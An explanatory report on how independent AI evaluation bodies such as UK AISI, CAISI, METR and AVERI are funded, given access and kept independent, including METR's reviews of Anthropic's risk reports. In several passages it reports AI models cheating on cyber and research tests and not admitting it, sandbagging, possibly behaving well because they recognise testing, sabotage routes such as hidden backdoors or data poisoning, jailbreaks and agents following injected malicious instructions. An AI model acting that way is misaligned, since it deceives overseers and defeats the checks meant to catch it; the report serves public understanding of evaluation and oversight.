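# How Independent AI Evaluation Bodies Are Organised, Funded and Opened to Foreign Partners

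## What evaluation bodies do and what they need

AI evaluation bodies test artificial intelligence models that someone else built, or check the builder's claims about safety. They focus on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some evaluation bodies belong to governments, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others are private and mostly non-profit. METR, for instance, studies what models can do when they act on their own, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that lobbies for outside checks on AI companies, estimated that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide.

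Developers also test their own models, usually with more people and computing power than any outsider has, but they have products to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, argues that commercial pressure can push safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early, and that close-knit teams stop voicing doubts. Two outside evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, have already found safety problems before release that developers then addressed. An evaluator that works with several companies can also pass good safeguards from one to another, though this worries the companies because they are rivals.

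### Testing, reviewing and auditing

People use the words "evaluation" and "audit" loosely for three different jobs.

The most common activity is testing models. The evaluator gives a model a set of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses to learn what it can do (such as plan a cyberattack), how it tends to behave (such as whether it deceives its users) or how well its safeguards hold. UK AISI tested both the capabilities and the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Its experts then needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets round its refusals in general.

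Reviewing a developer's own safety report is closer to refereeing a scientific paper. The developer argues in writing that some risk is low, and the reviewer judges whether the evidence supports that. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, calls this confirmation. It can mean rerunning a sample of the developer's tests, checking whether they measure what they are supposed to measure, or tracing the reasoning from results to conclusion. A typical flaw is to treat a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting harmfully on their own at very low but not fully negligible, and the company published it in October 2025 alongside METR's independent review. For a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy of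 the report. Seeing the full text lets a reviewer tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. The weakness of the method is that a safeguard may not work in practice as the documents say it should.

An audit covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues define it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. They want this wider scope because an accurate finding about one model can give a misleading picture of the company. A developer runs many models at once, and it may have a well-behaved public product but also an internal tool with far broader permissions. It may also secure its public interface but leave the files that contain the model vulnerable to theft. An auditor therefore examines the models, who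 decides on a release, and how the company uses its computing hardware.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the team that later became METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, had access to several versions of the model. The team ran a similar exercise with Anthropic's Claude. Some people took METR for an auditor as a result, but METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited either model and called the exercises informal pilots or research collaborations. The team had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would inform the decision to deploy. Finally, the team's access was too limited for an audit. It could not fine-tune GPT-4, that is, train it further on chosen tasks, which can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss. It also never had the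 version that OpenAI released, which included improvements relevant to the abilities being tested.

Full auditing of frontier developers did not exist at the end of 2025 by the standard of Brundage and colleagues, although they count METR's review of the Anthropic pilot report among the first examples of auditing at their lowest level of rigour. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* focused more on the companies themselves, assessing the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

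### What access lets an evaluator find out

Black-box access lets an evaluator put inputs into a model and read its outputs, but not see its internal workings or the company's records. With this access, an evaluator can show that a model is able to write working code for a computer break-in, but cannot show that a model lacks an ability, because the evaluator may have prompted it badly. The worst behaviour found in a test is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

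Deeper access comes in several kinds. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's operation, such as its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it produces before answering). This helps evaluators detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. White-box access opens the architecture, the weights (the model's learned numbers) and the activations (the values it computes as it runs), so that researchers can study how the model produces an answer. Brundage and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for access to everything around the model: training data, source code, logs, internal documents, the ability to fine-tune, and "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual refusals. Evaluators want helpful-only versions because a refusal hides whether the model could have answered.

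The less access evaluators have, the less a reader should rely on their findings. Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance and roughly estimate their costs.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, chain of thought, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that take skill to elicit; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
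| 2 | Months; gray-box access, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Trouble in areas the auditor did not sample; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
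| 4 | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they judged that only the lowest level was achievable immediately. They expected the next level to be achievable by the middle of the year, and thought the two highest might be ready in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

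Actual practice was well behind that. As of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as the public, and a few had early or privileged access. The deepest access Brundage and colleagues knew of gave non-profits some chain of thought, helpful-only model versions, limited documentation and one staff interview. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks to test. Developers sometimes changed a model during a test without telling the testers, and often updated their systems afterwards without inviting evaluators back, so published results could quickly become outdated.

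During 2026 access improved greatly for a few evaluators and hardly at all for the rest. Researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent part of July and August examining OpenAI's internal monitoring, with access to code, documents and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, a first step towards embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Testing before release was still rushed. NPR reported that SecureBio had agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

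### What evaluators must guard

With access comes material that could do damage in the wrong hands. It falls into four kinds.

Evaluators may need access to company secrets that would help a competitor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the assessors under OpenAI's November agreement may see source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

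Hazardous knowledge differs because the evaluator often produces it. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a specialist may write questions about laboratory protocols, concentrating on the steps where amateurs usually fail. The questions and their answer key may be too dangerous to publish.

Unpublished test questions need protection from the model's developer. If the company trains a model on them, the next score shows only that the model has seen the test. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often declined to promise not to train on evaluation data. They suggest adding distinctive text, called canary data, to private test sets to reveal later whether a model has trained on it.

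Evaluation bodies also need access to unreleased or unsafeguarded models. OpenAI (2026) gives some outside testers versions with lowered safeguards so that they can measure what a model can do in a cyberattack without those restrictions. An attacker who gained access to such a version through a tester could use the same capabilities. At two testing partners, the models themselves went beyond the limits of the test.

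### Four resources and who controls them

Every evaluation body needs access, expertise, money and legal standing. At present it commands few of them itself.

Developers still control access under the new agreements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessing team and chooses which staff the assessors may speak to. Governments also depend on developers for access. The US government obtained pre-release access to new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI through agreements with the companies, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). When OpenAI said it had fixed the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration.

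Developers have strong influence over the supply of expertise, though not full control, because they employ many of the specialists and can pay more than governments. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. UK AISI reports over 100 technical staff. METR has perhaps 21 to 50, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by models, has 15 to 20. Qualified evaluators often used to work for a developer, hold shares in one or have friends at one.

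Evaluation bodies get their money from philanthropists, AI developers and, for government institutes, taxpayers. UK AISI receives £66 million a year. Some bodies also receive help in kind. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and its work with non-public models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Legal standing means a right to examine a model or a company, and to have the findings count. Only public authorities can grant it by law, and they mostly have not. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary. The US framework for reviewing advanced models, which the administration completed by August 2026, is also voluntary, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super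 Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord six companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary too. The signatories pledged to work with an independent external "auditor or evaluator", terms that can mean very different amounts of scrutiny. The European Union comes nearest to an obligation. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, but no developer has to sign.

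Whoever holds one of these resources has some leverage over the evaluator, so independence matters for every kind of body. Independence here means being free to choose methods, reach conclusions and publish them without undue influence from the developer or a funder. An evaluator can have one of these freedoms without the others. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a full 61-page report on its monitoring but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. Apollo's November terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give it more freedom to publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

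### Five positions and four questions

There are five main views on how to organise the work. The first is that government institutes should do it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers to cover, these institutes could be faster and more independent than a private industry that would first have to be built. The second is that non-profits funded by donations should do it, so that no developer pays for the evaluation of its own models. Third, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, would place evaluators inside the companies, because the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. Fourth, advocates of a licensed market want private firms, called independent verification organisations, to evaluate models under the supervision of a public authority. The fifth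 view is that countries should share the work through a network of national institutes, each contributing tests and expertise that the others lack.

These views differ on four questions. Is sensitive material safer when only a few organisations hold it, or does gathering it in one place just make that place a more attractive target? Are there enough experts to staff many bodies, or would spreading them out leave every body too weak to challenge a developer? Does an evaluator's funding source affect its findings? Which country's law gives an evaluator access to a developer in another country?

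## Government institutes

Much of what governments know about the weapons and cyberattacks that worry evaluators is secret. A state institute can hire people with security clearances and use this knowledge in its tests. Private bodies mostly cannot, although some of their staff hold clearances. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager et al., 2025) argues that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible with the most sensitive material.

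CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, the agreements support testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. UK AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

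A government can also work with all the developers at once, even though they compete and keep secrets from one another. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all worked with CAISI.

A tax-funded institute does not depend on developers hiring it again, and it can pay for tests that have no obvious customer. UK AISI spent five months building its hardest cyberattack test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Two OpenAI models solved it on its first use, one of them in just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported the institute's view that lower-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is.

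A public mandate should also make it easier to publish bad news. UK AISI found that all five frontier models it checked had cheated in cyber tests, and that most did not admit it when questioned (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### When an audit needs a public body

Governments can leave some of the work to private bodies. To find a rule for dividing it, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine regimes from industries where auditing is already routine. Most are American, and they include aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, approval of radio devices and the auditing of company accounts. The paper divides each audit into three jobs: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors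 collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors.

From these cases they derived a procedure in three steps.

1. **Decide how critical the audit is.** An audit is critical if failure could badly hurt third parties, if the risks are poorly understood, if the company's claims are expensive to verify, or if the auditor must handle sensitive information. A critical audit calls for a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. Letting the company pick its own auditor is acceptable only where people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised.
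2. **Ask who can do it efficiently.** This depends on who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them, and on how many audits the industry needs. A public body can inspect a handful of companies but would struggle with thousands of radio devices. If there are many audits and they involve little sensitive information, private firms can do them.
3. **Match the auditor to the job.** Public bodies are independent and can get clearances, but they are slow to move resources around. Auditors appointed by a public body bring specialist skills, though tendering takes time. Auditors chosen by the company are flexible, but they have a reason to be lenient if they want to be chosen again. The company's own staff know the product best and are the least independent.

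Applying the procedure to advanced AI, Stein and colleagues divide the work between public bodies and a private market under public oversight. They want public bodies directly involved in tests for critical risks, especially tests that need gray-box or white-box access. They would leave black-box tests to the private market, along with audits of a developer's governance and security, because such audits are already mature in other industries. However, they also describe security audits of AI companies as sensitive, which makes them an awkward fit for the private market. A large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for its share of the work.

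The evidence behind the rule is fairly thin. The study describes who audits what, but does not measure whether the audits work. Its rankings rest on rough proxies, such as the number of Google News results as a measure of public concern about a risk. The study acknowledges that nuclear and aviation regulators may owe their role as much to politics and history as to good design. In 2024 it also described the criticality of advanced AI as unclear. The argument that advanced AI is critical is stronger now that models can break into simulated corporate networks unaided.

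### Who should write the tests

One organisation can develop an evaluation and another can run it. Thurnherr and colleagues describe four ways to develop one. A government institute can do it alone, which is secure and independent but costly, and does little to build up other evaluators. The institute can also work with contracted experts, which adds skills but requires more coordination. A government, foundation or AI developer can give a third party a grant to work alone, which encourages experiment and replication but gives the government less control over quality. Finally, the AI developer can write the evaluation itself, which brings plenty of expertise but creates an obvious conflict of interest.

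Thurnherr and colleagues refer to nine criteria for choosing among the routes but list only eight. The first four in the table concern the risk, and the rest concern the method.

| Criterion | How it affects the choice |
|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Few people can write good questions on, say, virology |
| Classified information | The more a test needs, the stronger the case for government |
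| Urgency | If harm could come soon and no good test exists, the fastest developer should write one |
| Incentives to prevent the harm | Government should do more where companies and private evaluators have competing interests |
| Access to the model | A test tailored to one model needs deeper access than a test that works on any model |
| Cost | The developer of the test must be able to afford data, experts and computing power |
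| Expertise in the method | Some tests require skill in prompting or knowledge of a model's inner workings |
| Ease of checking | Government can more safely adopt an outsider's test if it is well documented and others have replicated it |

A government would use the criteria to identify who can develop a given test, then choose the most suitable candidate by weighing speed against independence. The paper applies this approach to three cases. A white-box test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons should stay inside government, because it may need classified data and deep access. For tests of how much a model helps people with public information about biological weapons, the paper recommends that the government fund several third parties and perhaps require developers to write tests too. It recommends the same for black-box tests of cyber misuse.

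The second case weakens the argument from secrecy. Much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance, because an evaluator can learn a lot from how well a model troubleshoots ordinary laboratory methods. The work that only a state can do is important but may be a small part of the total.

### UK AISI and CAISI in late 2026

AISI describes itself as a research organisation within DSIT. It has no regulatory powers and depends on developers' cooperation to test models before launch. It is well connected, however. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, as interim director. The institute publishes test results, research and software tools, and has released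 an incident report about its own agents' unsanctioned behaviour during a cyber evaluation.

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into a centre that the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls "pro-innovation". In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. It reports to NIST's director, and no statute sets out its role.

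CAISI is also small. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a federal technology fund raises that to about $15 million. Transformer calculates that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. CAISI employs only US citizens, and NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on September 30, lists six teams, none of which is hiring.

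CAISI may get more money. For 2027, the administration asked Congress for $28 million, up from a base of $11 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would cut NIST's total laboratory funding from $844 million to $729 million. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need about $100 million.

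An institute's size seems to affect its results. Transformer reports that UK AISI is credited with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none, in the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. This is imperfect evidence, because the developers decide what goes into those documents and CAISI may report some findings only within government. CAISI's staff also have a strong technical reputation and include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI.

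### Political control

CAISI's troubles in 2026 came more from the White House than from the developers. In April it removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the reason was Burns's earlier job at Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July, and NIST's director has been acting head since.

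In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented a new executive order. They also had it take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing models for internal use.

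In July NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and CAISI and UK AISI jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. NIST's list of news shows no later evaluation of any model, though CAISI still issues guidance, such as a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's performance. CAISI has therefore published nothing new since the June order about the American models that most Americans use.

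Members of both parties objected. The office of Republican Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that even the assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the president's own AI plan had called for CAISI to study both.

There are good reasons to keep some findings secret. Details of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker, and tests that draw on classified intelligence may produce results that nobody can publish. But secrecy can also hide findings that embarrass the government or a favoured company, and outsiders cannot tell why a finding was withheld. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that five Democratic senators asked how the administration decides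 to restrict access to advanced models, and requested an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary. CAISI could address part of the secrecy problem by publishing its assessments in the same form.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Critics feared that political appointees would soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring CAISI more influence and money. CAISI tested the Anthropic models that the administration restricted in 2026, but Transformer found that its results seemed to have had little influence on the decision.

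A government institute therefore needs independence from the state as well as from developers. The state funds CAISI and can dismiss its director and stop publication, which gives it more power over CAISI than any single developer has. Some developers even supported CAISI. OpenAI urged officials to preserve CAISI's role, perhaps because companies expected security agencies to be slower and less predictable.

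Putting CAISI into law would help somewhat, because Congress could set its duties and budget so that an administration could not quietly wind it down. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it from the Commerce Department, which mainly promotes economic growth, to a department with its own national security expertise, such as Energy. Neither step would protect CAISI's findings unless Congress also specified in law who decides what it may publish.

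### Access, pay and national interest

A statute of that kind would also do little to stop developers from refusing access. The June executive order asks companies to submit advanced models up to 30 days before they release them to other partners, but compliance is voluntary. Developers can also refuse UK AISI. Stein and colleagues recommend that regulators guarantee access and consider making audits a legal requirement. Until governments do so, a state institute has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, much as a private evaluator does, although developers may be more reluctant to offend a government.

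Government pay is another constraint. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to serve "tours of duty", a few years in government before they return to industry. That might attract people who would never accept a government salary for a whole career. It would also fill the institute with former and future employees of the companies it tests, and the removal of Burns will do little to encourage Anthropic's staff to apply. Higher salaries alone would not make CAISI bigger, though, because every team is closed to new applicants.

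A state also has an interest in the success of its own AI industry, and in the US promoting that success is official policy. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" as one of the centre's tasks. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the adoption of American AI, at home and abroad, as one of its areas of focus.

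The effect on CAISI's work is visible in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* opens with Lutnick's comment that "American AI dominates". DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. Nothing suggests that CAISI invented these numbers, and its later report on GLM-5.2 found that model potentially more resistant to such attacks than other Chinese open-weight models. National interest is more likely to affect which models CAISI examines in public and what ministers and secretaries say about the results.

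Britain has fewer frontier developers of its own to protect, but its government also wants AI to make the country richer. A minister told Parliament that UK AISI works with security experts to ensure that AI delivers on its potential for growth (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Contracting the work out

Hiring private evaluators addresses several of these objections. The institute would keep the classified work and the final judgement, and contract out for skills it cannot afford to keep on staff. Stein and colleagues suggest that the public body appoint auditors with the right expertise from a pool, with a mix of taxes and industry fees funding the system. Thurnherr and colleagues add that the government could negotiate access to models on an evaluator's behalf, so that the evaluator depends less on contracts with developers. It could also take on some of the evaluator's legal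 liability for the first few years. CAISI already has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to study data and models without exposing the secrets in them.

Using contractors also creates conflicts of interest. Stein and colleagues warn that many publicly appointed auditors in other industries also do consulting work, so a government appointment does not guarantee independence. The institute needs enough experts on its own staff to recognise when a contractor's work is bad, and a very small institute may not have them.

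Contracting with an outside evaluator does not remove political control, since a government that can stop its own institute from publishing can put the same condition in a contract. An evaluator with several sources of money could turn down such a contract. Thurnherr and colleagues also favour diverse funding, because public budgets can shrink and because they do not want a government institute to become a single point of failure.

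## Non-profits funded by donors

A non-profit with many donors can turn down a contract from a government as easily as one from a developer. It doesn't lose a customer when it publishes an unwelcome finding, and ministers can't order it to stop publishing. After the White House told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, METR published three assessments of Anthropic in October and November.

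Donations also let an evaluation body choose its subject. METR calls independent funding crucial to pursuing the most promising research, and it has chosen to study whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. SecureBio concentrates on biology. Both have worked on the risk report Anthropic issued in August. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, while METR reviewed the chapters on misalignment (models acting on goals nobody intended) and on AI that automates research. The drawback of specialising is that readers get expert opinions on separate chapters, but nobody vouches for the whole company.

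### Money from developers and their staff

METR's first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives government funding from UK AISI and earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks. The Office oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI.

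Another non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has looser rules. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee who led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-founded it to make outside auditing of frontier developers effective and universal. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank that will run a few pilot audits but does not aim to become a large auditor.

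| Source of support | METR | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers' money | Has not accepted any | Names no frontier developer among its donors |
| Developers' employees | Cannot accept gifts that employees of frontier developers make or direct | Has accepted gifts from several non-executive employees and former employees |
| Free use of models | Uses a significant amount for evaluations, research and engineering | Has had offers from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab |
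| Governments | UK AISI; a small contract with the European AI Office | Names none |

METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees matters because they often own shares in their employer. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make many of its staff rich enough to be major donors. An evaluator that relied on them would have a financial interest in Anthropic's share price even if Anthropic never paid it anything. Taking gifts only from staff below executive level would not solve this, since an ordinary engineer may also own a lot of stock. The risk is smaller for AVERI because no single donor provides most of its money and because it mainly designs audits, so it will seldom have to judge a company that employs one of its donors.

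AVERI's donors also include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, and the lobby group Fathom. AVERI wants insurers to consider audits when setting premiums. Such donors have no reason to go easy on developers, but they have an interest in more audits being done.

Free use of models is harder to judge. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and a long evaluation can use many tokens. Letting an evaluator test a company's model for free raises little concern, but METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering. It would otherwise have to pay for these, so in practice they are a donation in kind. METR's general policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in the relevant assessment. Disclosure lets readers give a finding less weight, but it does not remove the incentive.

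Staff of both organisations helped to write AEF-1, the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, of which AVERI is a founding member. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Common terms should help small evaluators most, because they make it harder for a developer to pick the evaluator that asks for least. The standard has had limited force so far. SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra model fell far short of it.

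Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" to follow. The gold standard would settle practical questions, such as when a company should tell auditors how it trains its models, whether those conversations should happen on its premises, and whether auditors should work on company laptops.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed several of these reports in 2026, and its reviews show how much an evaluator can learn and publish without taking money from the developer.

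| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | One detail about training, which METR reworded |
| May: automated research | An unpublished supplement, including the questions in a staff survey | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
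| October: misalignment | Only the internal version of the August risk report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| November: how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Sensitive internal data, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | Redaction of anything non-public | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic defines sabotage as actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered eight ways this could happen, such as a model hiding back doors in code to help future models, or poisoning the data on which those models train. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it was less impressed by Anthropic's reasoning. Opus 4.6 might have behaved well because it recognised that Anthropic was testing it, and Anthropic had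 not studied this possibility in depth. The model had also misbehaved in minor ways that Anthropic's assessment missed. It cheated in 19 runs on METR's tasks, compared with five for its predecessor, although METR counted the two differently. METR was uncertain about one of the four main claims in Anthropic's report, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

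METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it only exists after a release, so a review that relies on it cannot inform a company's decision whether to release the model.

METR also checked the five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report. It concluded that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic and taught the public little, though part of one passage could have stayed in. Readers have to take more on trust where Anthropic answered METR's objections in private. METR dropped three minor criticisms after such exchanges, and for two of them it told readers what it had learned. For the third, which concerned why Opus 4.6 refused safety research requests less often than earlier models, METR disclosed only that Anthropic had shared some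 information about the cause.

In a private answer to METR, Anthropic said that its own test of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the published score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to conceal its actions, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

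### The staff survey

Anthropic had few tests left that were hard enough to show what Opus 4.6 could not do, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three said this was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and later reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

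In March METR warned that the follow-up might have put pressure on the five, but it accepted that all of them had changed their answers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had repeated this mistake in its own first review and discovered it only because it looked again with more information. Even then, it saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five.

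The survey had other faults. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "less than 50%", so a unanimous result was consistent with any risk from zero to nearly 50%. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option for probabilities below 1%.

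METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which claimed only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. If AI systems ran every experiment while people just chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic also had not shown that automation would reach AI research before other dangerous fields, such as biological weapons research. METR thought this likely but did not investigate it deeply because it lacks the expertise.

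METR wrote that, with only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It ultimately agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any of the relevant sciences. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it, including the criticism of its evidence, without cuts.

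### How METR handles revised reports

Anthropic revised both reports in response to METR's criticisms, which improved the reports but made them harder to review. If METR had published only its verdict on the corrected text, readers would not have learned what was wrong with the original. Publishing only its verdict on the original would have meant criticising errors that Anthropic was about to fix.

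METR published two reviews each time and advised readers to use the earlier one, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones from the second March review, and two from the second May review, including the one about the miscounted answer. It wrote these second reviews before Anthropic had published its corrections, and promised another update if the final text differed in any important way.

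METR comments on drafts of the documents it judges, so it is partly their editor. Publishing its original criticisms lets readers see how much it contributed.

### More access and more redactions

The October review was smaller in scope. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report, under terms that predated Anthropic's promise of deeper access. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They made small changes after hearing from the company but did not change their conclusions.

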